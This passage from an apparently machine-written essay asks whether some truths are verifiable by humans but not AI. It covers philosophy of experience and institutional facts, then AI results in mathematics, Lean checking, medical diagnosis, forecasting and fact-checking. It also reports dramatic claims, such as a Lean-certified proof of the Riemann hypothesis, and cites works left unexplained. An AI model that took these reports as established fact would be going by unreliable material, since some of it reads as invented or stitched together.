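The theorem applies to any imperfect judge, and Dorner and colleagues explicitly include crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers' majority view is no more accurate than the model they are judging, their marks can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. This limit does not apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing one, as with factoring a large number.

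The theorem is about estimating a model's overall accuracy and does not limit how reliably a judge can check a single claim. For example, a proof assistant can verify a proof even if no one knows how often the model that wrote it is right.

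## Truths about experience and truths that human judgement settles

An expert who marks a model's answers can be wrong, because the right answer does not depend on the expert's opinion. But the truth of some claims does seem to depend on what people experience or decide. Only Anna feels Anna's toothache. A joke amuses an audience only if people in it find it funny, and a jury trial ends in a conviction only if the jury finds the defendant guilty. Claims like these are the most promising examples of truths that humans can verify and no AI could, if there are any.

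### Knowing one's own pain

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two ideas in the phrase "privileged access". One is that people's beliefs about their own minds are more secure than their other beliefs. The other is that people reach these beliefs by a method that nobody else can use to learn about their minds.

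Bertrand Russell and others explained both ideas in terms of acquaintance, which is awareness of something without any intermediary. Someone who sees a wet pavement infers that it rained last night, but Anna doesn't infer her toothache from the way she is holding her jaw. Many philosophers add that a sensation has no hidden nature that could differ from how it feels. If so, Anna could not have this awareness without the ache, and feeling it meets the definition of verification better than any instrument does, since an instrument can mislead, as when an X-ray shows a shadow on a healthy tooth.

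William James objected that contact with a feeling is not enough for knowledge, because Anna also has to classify it as pain rather than, say, cold. Other philosophers compare saying "I'm in pain" to wincing. On the most radical version of this view, the sentence is no more true or false than "ouch", so Anna has verified nothing. Most philosophers who make the comparison today think the sentence can still express knowledge.

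Whichever account is right, other humans do not share Anna's advantage, because her friend Ben cannot feel her toothache either. The philosopher David Armstrong thought this difference between Anna and Ben could in principle disappear. He regarded introspection as one mental process scanning others, and saw no reason why a scanner could not be linked to someone else's mind. Acquaintance theorists would answer that such a link could misfire, whereas Anna is directly aware of her pain.

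### Mistakes about one's own experience

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect on it calmly. For example, most people say they see a fairly wide area of their desk sharply at any one moment, but the eye picks up fine detail only in a central area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Someone who looks straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card in from the side must bring it almost to the centre of their view before they can tell a jack from a queen.

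The card test measures what people can detect, not what they experience, since the brain might fill in what they cannot detect. So Schwitzgebel also asked people to attend to the areas they were not looking at. Most decided that their experience there was much less clear than they had first said. One of their two judgements was a large mistake, though it may have been the second.

Experts disagree about their experience too. At a seminar in 2002, philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and feelings such as discomfort. Seventeen concluded that it does and eight that it doesn't. Unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about their own experience.

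Schwitzgebel also says that his wife often sees anger in his face when he has sincerely looked for it in himself and found none, and that she is usually right. This is an anecdote, with no independent check on who was right. But if another person can sometimes detect anger better than the angry person can, an AI system with a camera might too.

Pain is a better case for privileged access. Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain. But he notes that people confuse mild pains with itches, and that a football player may sincerely deny being hurt. He suspects that people are so confident about their experience because nobody shows them that they were wrong. Anna is therefore probably the best judge of her own severe toothache, but not of everything in her mind.

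Brain scans do not remove the need for a person's own report of pain. Researchers learn which brain activity accompanies pain by scanning people who say they are in pain, so some of the uncertainty in those reports carries over to the scans. Suppose reports of pain are right 95% of the time and a scan agrees with them 90% of the time. The scan is then right between 85% and 95% of the time, depending on how many of the wrong reports it disagrees with. Researchers can check whether reports, behaviour and scans are consistent, but they have no independent way to confirm that someone is in pain. A scan could still help with a patient who cannot speak. A doctor and an AI system would face the same uncertainty in reading it, though the doctor has felt pain.

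### What Mary learns

A famous thought experiment suggests that having had an experience gives people access to a truth about others. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Through books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued as follows:

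1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical about other people.
2. On her release, she learns something about them, namely what it is like for them to see red.
3. Some truths about people are therefore not physical.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, but an AI system that had read everything about colour and never experienced it would be in Mary's position. Most people share the intuition behind the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites a survey in which 82% of respondents said Mary would not know what it is like to see red while she was in the room.

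Replying to critics in *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) stressed that the knowledge Mary lacked was about other people's experiences. Before her release, there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to know. After it, she learns about other people's experiences by generalising from her own. Jackson imagines her remembering a lecture on scepticism about other minds and worrying that one case is too few to generalise from. She decides that she does know what others experience, though Jackson admits he cannot disprove the sceptic.

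Having the experience is also not enough by itself. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin describes Marianna, who leaves a similar room but at first sees only abstract paintings and arbitrarily coloured furniture. She is then shown a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, but cannot say which one matches the way a clear sky looks to other people. Even a machine that experienced nothing could identify the matching slide by comparing the light from the slides with the light from the sky. Such a machine might still lack Marianna's knowledge of what the blue slide looks like.

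Some people lack that knowledge too. Knut Nordby, a real specialist in colour vision, could see no colours at all. Jackson also imagined Fred, who consistently sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. Other people could study Fred's eyes and brain completely and still not know what his extra colour looks like. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar argument about humans and bats, which perceive by sonar. In each case, the difference is between those who have had an experience and those who have not, and people can be in either group.

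Physicalists have several replies to Jackson. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, and learns no new truth. Jackson answered that when Mary wonders whether other people have experiences like hers, she is not wondering about her own abilities, which she plainly has. Earl Conee proposed that Mary becomes acquainted with a quality she already knew all the facts about.

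A more popular reply is that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Suppose John knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, but of a fact he already knew under another description.

Jackson eventually gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he reasons that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes, so she has no good reason to think it concerns anything more than the physical. Seeing red gives her complicated information so quickly and easily that it seems to reveal something simple and new. He also says that someone could know what seeing red is like without ever having seen it, because a false memory trace would be enough.

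### Whether the joke was funny

Human responses may also help make a claim true. Pettit (2005) explains in *Response-Dependence Theories* that a concept such as "red" is response-dependent if something is red exactly when it would look red under normal conditions. The response must also, in some sense, come before the truth of the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* illustrates this with a question from Plato. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly those acts that are pious. Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks they are pious because the gods love them.

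The philosopher Crispin Wright has developed Euthyphro's option for colour. On this account, people's best judgements determine what is red. A best judgement is one made by an attentive person with normal eyesight in good conditions, such as outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day. If this account is right, a best judgement about red cannot be false, so no AI system could be more accurate about red than people at their best. But AI could still establish every truth about red that people can, because a machine could learn which surfaces people judge to be red in good light and then recognise them, even at dusk, when people make mistakes.

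Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, argues that many social concepts depend on people's actual responses, not just the responses they would have. For example, something is popular in a group only if many people in the group actually like it. Whether a joke is funny may depend on how a suitable audience would react, but whether it amused Tuesday's audience depends on how that audience did react. A comedian can find out by listening for laughter, and so can an AI system with a microphone, though either may mistake polite laughter for genuine amusement.

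Sharing the audience's sense of humour may help someone to tell which jokes work, but it isn't necessary. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no human feelings who knew enough about human bodies to predict every laugh. The Martian would know which jokes had worked even though it would not know what amusement feels like, just as Mary does not know what seeing colour is like.

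It is less clear whether beauty and right conduct depend on human responses in this way. If they do, an AI system would have to learn about those responses, as it would with colour. If they don't, human judgement about them is not guaranteed to be right. If some claims about beauty or right conduct are only matters of opinion, neither humans nor AI can verify them.

### Giving a verdict and finding out what it was

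A court's verdict depends on a decision by people with the power to make it, not on how anyone would respond in ideal conditions. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, calls facts of this general kind institutional. A knife cuts because of its shape, but a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only because people collectively accept it as money. Anyone who thinks the bill isn't money is still mistaken.

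Searle explains this by distinguishing two meanings of "subjective". Pains are subjective in their existence, because a pain exists only if somebody feels it. "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is subjective in the sense that it is a matter of opinion. Money and elections also depend on people's attitudes for their existence, but facts about them are not matters of opinion, and an outsider can discover them.

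When a jury convicts a woman of theft, its decision makes her a convict. A reporter can verify this from the court record, because the record would normally be different if the jury had acquitted her. An AI system can read the same record. Neither the reporter nor the AI system had the authority to convict her, but they didn't need it to find out what the jury decided.

The jury's decision did not make it true that she stole anything. In its *April 2025 newsletter* (2025), the National Registry of Exonerations reported 147 exonerations in the United States in 2024, with an average of 13.5 years lost to imprisonment. An exoneration could also be mistaken, but a conviction and a later exoneration can't both be right about whether the person committed the crime. The jurors had to find out from evidence whether she stole anything, and an AI system could examine much of the same evidence.

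Some rules let an official's word settle everything. Hindriks imagines a game in which a goal counts exactly when the referee calls it, so a bribed referee changes the score even without believing the call. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that law works like this. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* describes how he contrasted law with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. But judges have some discretion. Hindriks argues that the text of the US constitution usually fixes whether a law conflicts with it, but that a Supreme Court ruling can settle a case the text leaves open. Until the court rules on such a case, there is nothing to verify, so people and machines can only predict the outcome.

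Institutions can also give machines the power to decide. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system, whose calls now decide points. Juries consist of people because present law requires it. If the law changed to let an AI system deliver verdicts, the system would gain a new power but would not necessarily get any better at finding out whether a defendant stole something.

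### Being answerable for the result

Some writers hold that verification requires somebody who is answerable for the result. If they are right, reading a court record is not enough for verification. Cabitza and Colombo, for example, reserve responsibility for people and institutions. An engineer who declares a bridge safe takes a position on whether the claim is right, unlike a pressure gauge, which only displays a number. She must be able to give her reasons, answer objections and change her mind if they are good, as well as accept blame if the bridge collapses. On this view, an AI system's output is only evidence until someone who is answerable in this way endorses it.

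Some theories of self-knowledge also link responsibility to knowledge. Akeel Bilgrami holds that a belief is a commitment, which requires being ready to criticise oneself for failing to live up to it. Tyler Burge argues that people have a duty to keep their beliefs consistent and in line with the evidence. They could not do this without relying on judgements about what they believe, so the duty entitles them to rely on those judgements. Both write about knowledge of one's own mind, but a similar argument might apply to knowledge of bridges.

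The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for such theories. A man knows where his dog is only if his belief depends on where the dog is, and being responsible for the belief does not create that dependence. Likewise, if the engineer signs whatever the software reports, her signature determines who has to explain and pay when a bridge falls down, but it doesn't change how many unsafe bridges pass.

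Fear of blame may make a bridge inspector pass fewer unsafe bridges but reject more safe ones, and both effects would appear in her error rates. A sniffer dog can't give reasons or accept blame, but its reaction can still depend on whether a suitcase contains explosives.

A defender can reply that the dog only detects, and that its handler verifies. That is a reasonable use of "verify", and it matters when deciding who should be allowed to certify a bridge. But it limits an AI system's authority, not what the system can find out. Answerability also isn't limited to individual humans, since courts already hold companies liable. Whether an AI system could be answerable in the engineer's sense, by understanding criticism and caring about it, may depend on what kind of mind it could have.

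### What depends on machine minds

Verdicts and signatures give no example of a truth that humans can verify and no AI could. Experience may give one, but only if we assume that Mary learns a new truth, and that no AI system could have experiences like ours or learn what they are like in some other way.

| | Mary learns a new truth | Mary gains only an ability, acquaintance or a new way of knowing an old fact |
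|---|---|---|
| **Some AI could know what human experiences are like** | No such truth is closed to all AI | No such truth is closed to all AI |
| **No AI could know this** | Truths about what human experiences are like are closed to AI | AI lacks something that people have, but no fact is closed to it |

Even if both assumptions hold, the truths closed to AI systems concern only what experiences are like. An AI system could still gather evidence that Anna was in pain, and might do so better than Ben. Ben would know something about what her pain was like if it resembled his own.

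Anna's thought "I am in pain" is not another example, because this kind of knowledge separates one person from everyone else, including other humans. Jackson points out that even if other people learned what Fred's extra colour looked like, they would not have Fred's knowledge that he himself was seeing it.

Philosophers disagree about the second assumption, and nobody has settled the first. Asking a language model whether it has experiences is a poor test, because a model that learned from human descriptions of pain could write "it hurts" whether or not it felt anything. Developers could also train it to deny having feelings, so a denial would not settle the question either. If an AI system had experiences unlike any that humans have, people would be in Mary's position with respect to them.

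## How humans and AI compare where the truth is known

Researchers can score people and AI systems on questions where the correct answer is established independently of the judge being tested. People can often establish whether a proof was valid, which illness a patient had or whether a predicted event took place, but they have no independent way to find out what a machine feels.

If an AI system is more accurate than people on even one class of claims, then human accuracy is not an upper limit for AI. There may still be truths that no machine can verify, and a test that left them out would not reveal them.

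An AI system that does worse than people this year may overtake them next year, so a poor result is evidence of a permanent limit only if somebody can explain why no later system could catch up.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made partial progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026).

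No group of mathematicians worked on the same problems under the same conditions, so the only human comparison is that nobody had published a solution. This is stronger evidence of difficulty for some problems than for others, because a problem can stay open for lack of interest.

An earlier result makes a better comparison. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. Mathematicians worked on the problem for eighty years before an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 by finding arrangements with about n<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already inspired further work.

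These results count against the argument that training on human judgement caps a model's accuracy, since no human text contained the answers. They do not affect the argument from Gödel's theorem, because Lucas and Penrose never denied that a machine could prove theorems that people had missed.

All this assumes the proofs are valid. About 45% of the October papers came with code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use the proof assistant Lean. The other 400 or so did not, and Chen notes OpenAI's warning that some results without formal proofs might contain errors.

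The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A person or a model can spread an error this way by building on earlier results without rechecking them.

Within a day, people had found mistakes in three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%. This is not the collection's error rate, because other mistakes may take much longer to find. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Kempe's proof. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The checking of the papers without formal proofs has certainly only begun.

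### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

With Lean, people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small program called the kernel does the checking. A human or AI may use any method to find a proof but must supply it in full detail. The kernel accepts only steps that the rules of logic allow. If a calculation loses a minus sign, the next line doesn't follow, and the kernel rejects the proof however convincing the surrounding text is.

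Mathematicians adopted Lean for their own work before AI wrote much of it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally check every result their work depends on. A mathematician who cites a theorem from another field usually relies on its author and referees, and Lean replaces part of that reliance with a check that anyone can repeat.

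The kernel establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in that number system. It can therefore prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would believe something false.

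Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results together with formal proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file in the release lists twelve main statements, so checking the translation into Lean means reading those twelve instead of 249 pages. The file also lists the axioms behind each result, which matters because an author who slipped in a false axiom could use it to prove anything.

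Twelve statements can still take some effort to check, because each one uses defined terms and a mistake may be several layers down in the definitions. The file lists the results as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them and human peer review had not begun. A human or AI reviewer can test a definition on cases with known answers. For example, if someone defined "prime" to include 1, checking in Lean whether 1 is prime would expose the mistake.

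What mathematicians meant by a question depends on them, but they have written it down in papers and textbooks, so an AI system can also do this last step by comparing a formal statement with those texts. If the original question was ambiguous, a human reader has the same problem as the AI system, and only the people who asked it can say which version they want answered.

### Diagnosing cases from a medical journal

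Diagnosing a patient also requires deciding what to look at. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, that tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. MAI-DxO reached the published diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. On the emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

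*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the test works. The physician or AI system is given two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if treatment would stay largely the same.

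This arrangement relies on language models at two points, so the researchers had physicians check both. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the second model on five. In four of those, they thought the model had been too strict.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

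In the 2025 version, 21 generalist physicians from the United States and Britain attempted the 56 most recent cases. They had a median of twelve years' experience and could not use search engines or other references. The table shows their results and those of several AI systems, which worked on all 304 cases.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
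| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician was right 41% of the time, less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, had most of MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians even without a panel, so adding the panel to o3 mainly saved money.

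The models may have read some of these cases during training and could have been repeating diagnoses they had seen. To check for this, the researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases until the system was finished. Most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on all 56 as on the older ones.

### When a second opinion leads to a test

The panel also tests the circularity argument, because the same model plays both the doctor who proposes a diagnosis and the doctor who objects to it. In *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, the Chinese column 字母榜 (2026) retells a case from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possible cause from the patient's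 gastric bypass and low fruit intake, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it.

The panel's suspicion came from a model, but the test measured the patient's vitamin C level independently of the model. If the level had been normal, the panel would have had to look for another explanation. A model's second opinion is more useful when it leads to a measurement like this one than when it only leads to another opinion.

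One case chosen for a paper can't show how often this helps. Nori and colleagues found that MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. Without a budget, o3's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody examined a patient in this study. When a physician or AI system ordered a test that the original doctors had not run, the Gatekeeper generated a plausible result. Nori and colleagues chose this approach because people had been able to tell from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. But some results in the simulation therefore came from a model that already had the diagnosis.

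Real patients are also harder to question than the Gatekeeper. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked whether he had drunk hand sanitiser, was told he had, confirmed it with a blood test and spent $795. But the Gatekeeper gave that answer, and a real patient might have denied it.

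Every patient in the 304 cases was seriously ill. The study measured how often MAI-DxO detected a disease, but Nori and colleagues say they could not measure how often it would find one in a healthy person. Suppose a system detects 83% of rare diseases but also wrongly reports a rare disease in 5% of people who don't have one. If one patient in a thousand has a rare disease, only about one in sixty of the system's reports will be right.

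The physicians were at a disadvantage too. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* gives their accuracy in the *Science* study as 22% without references and 36% with them, so references seem to have helped considerably. None of them could consult a specialist, as a general practitioner with a baffling patient normally would. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital.

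This test cannot show that AI is better than the medical profession as a whole. Answers are scored against the journal's published diagnoses, so human medicine gets 100% by definition. The test could not include a case that nobody ever solved, and if a published diagnosis was wrong, a system that found the right one would lose a mark.

The result refutes the idea that a model cannot be more accurate than a typical person in the field it learned from. The model probably draws on more knowledge than any one physician has, because it was trained on the work of many specialists. Abreu and colleagues produced this kind of advantage with simulated experts.

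MAI-DxO is also relevant to the argument that AI has no contact with the world. It had no physical contact with patients, but it chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and it changed its diagnosis in response to the answers. A hospital could send the same orders to a real laboratory, much as GPT-5 sent its mixtures to robots. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

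### Records of real emergencies

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a smaller study that used real patients' records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI reasoning model on patients whom Beth Israel's emergency department had already treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage (the first assessment on arrival) to hospital admission.

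In a comment for the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield reports that in triage the model o1 was right for 67% of 76 patients (about 51), while two senior physicians were right for 55% (about 42) and 50% (about 38). With so few patients, each percentage is uncertain by about eleven points either way, and all the patients came from one leading hospital.

The model worked only from text, so it depended on staff who had seen the patients and written down what they noticed. If a nurse had not recorded a rash, the model could not have found it. The study compares how well people and a model interpret the same kind of record, and does not test whether the model could have gathered the information itself.

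Xing points to another of the study's experiments, which tested decisions about managing a patient's care. Physicians who used GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and physicians without AI scored 34%. Xing suggests that the physicians may have deferred to the model without realising it. If they had mostly caught its mistakes and kept their own correct answers, they should have scored higher than the model alone.

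### Forecasts that events later decide

In forecasting, a forecaster gives a probability before anybody knows the answer, and its accuracy is judged against later events rather than answers written by human or AI experts. This tests how well the forecaster weighs incomplete evidence, which is part of judging most claims outside mathematics, but it doesn't verify that the event will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison that gives language models and people the same questions about future events. Its strongest human forecasters are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Scores are again based on squared error, adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% would get 0.25 before the adjustment.

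In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster who always gave 72% to the outcome that happened would score about 0.08, and one who always gave it 68% would score about 0.10.

GPT-4.5 was compared with the superforecasters' median forecast, not with a typical superforecaster's. Combining forecasts in this way cancels some individual errors.

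Models had already overtaken the general public and were improving by about 0.016 points a year. The institute projected that at this rate they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, though it considered any date between December 2025 and January 2028 plausible. Progress could slow down, but the gap in 2025 is weak evidence of a permanent limit because it had been shrinking.

In the summer of 2025, an AI system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with several hundred entrants, most of them human.

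These results weaken Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that language models cannot monitor their own uncertainty, at least if the claim is about reliability. A forecaster can score well on many questions only if it is confident mostly when it is right.

### Fact-checkers as the answer key

Professional fact-checkers publish a verdict and their evidence for each claim, and researchers often use the verdicts to grade language models. In November 2025, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had rated. The models did poorly on their own. Reasoning at length hardly helped, and web search helped moderately. Giving them PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled their average score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts.

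With those summaries, the models mostly repeated what the fact-checkers had found. Their poor results without the summaries are a weakness, and a reason not to ask a chatbot whether a politician told the truth. PolitiFact's journalists can also telephone a ministry or request a document, which the models in this study could not do. This is a limit of present practice, since developers could connect a model to a telephone.

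The study could not have found that a model was better than the fact-checkers, because it counted every disagreement as the model's mistake. If PolitiFact were wrong about 5% of the claims, a judge who was always right would score 95%. PolitiFact also uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and two careful people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a claim is "Half True" or "Mostly True".

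A study can avoid this problem by having someone else investigate the disagreements. Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in 2024 when they tested a program that splits a model's answer into separate factual claims and searches Google for evidence on each. The program agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then investigated 100 of the disagreements and judged the program right in 76.

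If those 100 cases were typical, the program was right and the crowdworkers wrong on about 21% of all the claims, while the reverse was true of at most 7%. But the crowdworkers had judged the claims against Wikipedia, whereas the program could search the whole web and so confirm true claims that Wikipedia didn't mention. The result shows that a program can outdo hurried crowdworkers who have a narrower source, but not that it can outdo professional fact-checkers.

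### Choosing between research proposals

AI's worst results come from TASTE, a test of research judgement that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Random guessing would give 50%, or 46 pairs, on average. The best model matched about 55, or 60%. Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so by guessing is higher, so even the best score is weak evidence of any skill at the task.

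In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. Greater ability in mathematics and programming therefore did not lead to closer agreement with experts about research. One would expect this from Jason Wei's verifier's law, since no quick check can show which of two research plans is better.

The experts' labels, however, record which proposal experts liked more, not which would have led to better research, so they are not a ground truth. Suppose each label came from one expert, and experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If each expert picked the better proposal 87% of the time, they would agree with one another 77% of the time. A judge who was always right would then match only 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

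But experts may also share a preference unrelated to quality, such as a liking for proposals that resemble their own work. They could then agree just as often while picking the better proposal no more often than chance. If a model disagreed with them, it might be a worse judge than they are or it might only lack their preference, and the labels can't be used to tell which.

To find out, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results. That could take months per pair, and people might still disagree about which result was more valuable.

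## How people could tell that an AI verifies better than they do

If an AI system disagrees with every expert about a question that nobody can settle, it may be wrong, or it may have noticed something they missed. People who cannot tell which have little reason to rely on it. Some conclude that AI could never get ahead of people at all:

1. An AI system's verdict counts as verified only once humans have confirmed it.
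2. Humans can confirm only what they could have verified by themselves.
3. AI systems can therefore never verify more than humans can.

The first step could mean that an AI system has not established anything until people confirm its verdict, or that people do not know whether it has established anything until they confirm the verdict.

The step is false under the first meaning, because a system has verified a claim if its result depends on whether the claim is true. Nobody else has to check it. A smoke alarm responds to smoke even in an empty house. Heawood had found the mistake in Kempe's proof before any other mathematician agreed. A radiologist can read a scan even though a ten-year-old cannot confirm the reading. If every verdict needed somebody else's confirmation, human verdicts would need it too, and each confirmation would need another.

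With the second meaning, the argument is about what people can know about AI, not what AI can verify. A limit on what people can know would still matter, because a hospital that can't tell good verdicts from bad ones shouldn't act on them. But that limit depends on the second step, and people can already confirm some things they couldn't have verified by themselves.

### A proof that nobody has read

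On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He made it with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and reading one at fifty pages a day would take almost fourteen years.

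The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result. They checked that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves the statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, in which they express "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

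De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. Mathematicians do want this, and it will probably take them years to get it from this proof. But people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which they had failed to establish in more than 160 years.

Pesce (2026), in *Limits of Truth*, separates verification from what he calls discernment, the ability to understand what has been verified and judge whether it was worth wanting. He argues that verification works however large the gap in ability is, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, but that discernment fails when the gap is large. If he is right, people may lose track of why an answer matters but still be able to tell that it is correct.

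A readable proof is not necessarily more reliable. On the day Alpöge released the code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### Questioning a prover that may be lying

Lean can check a proof only if it has every step. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power can become confident in a claim without seeing the steps, by questioning a much more powerful prover that it does not trust.

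Suppose Knut Nordby, a colour scientist who could see no colours, wanted to know whether a friend could tell a red ball from a green one that looked identical to him. He could hold one in each hand, put them behind his back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask the friend whether he had swapped them. A friend who saw no difference would be right half the time. If the friend was right twenty times in a row, Nordby could be confident that the balls differed in some way he couldn't see.

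Computer scientists use the same idea to show that two graphs are different. A graph is a set of numbered points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. For example, graph G is a chain with the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and graph H is a star with the lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. They are not isomorphic, because one point in H has three lines and no point in G does.

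Anyone can try all 24 ways of renumbering four points, but the number of ways to renumber 10,000 points has more than 35,000 digits. A prover can show that two graphs of that size are isomorphic by giving the right renumbering, which is easy to check. Nobody has proved that when two graphs are not isomorphic, there is always some short piece of evidence, like the star's three lines, that a checker could look at instead of trying every renumbering.

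Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, calls the prover Merlin and the checker Arthur. Merlin claims that G and H are not isomorphic, and Arthur tests him as follows:

1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. He renumbers the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, K, to Merlin.
3. Merlin says whether K came from G or from H.
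4. If Merlin is wrong, Arthur rejects the claim. If he is right, Arthur tosses the coin again.

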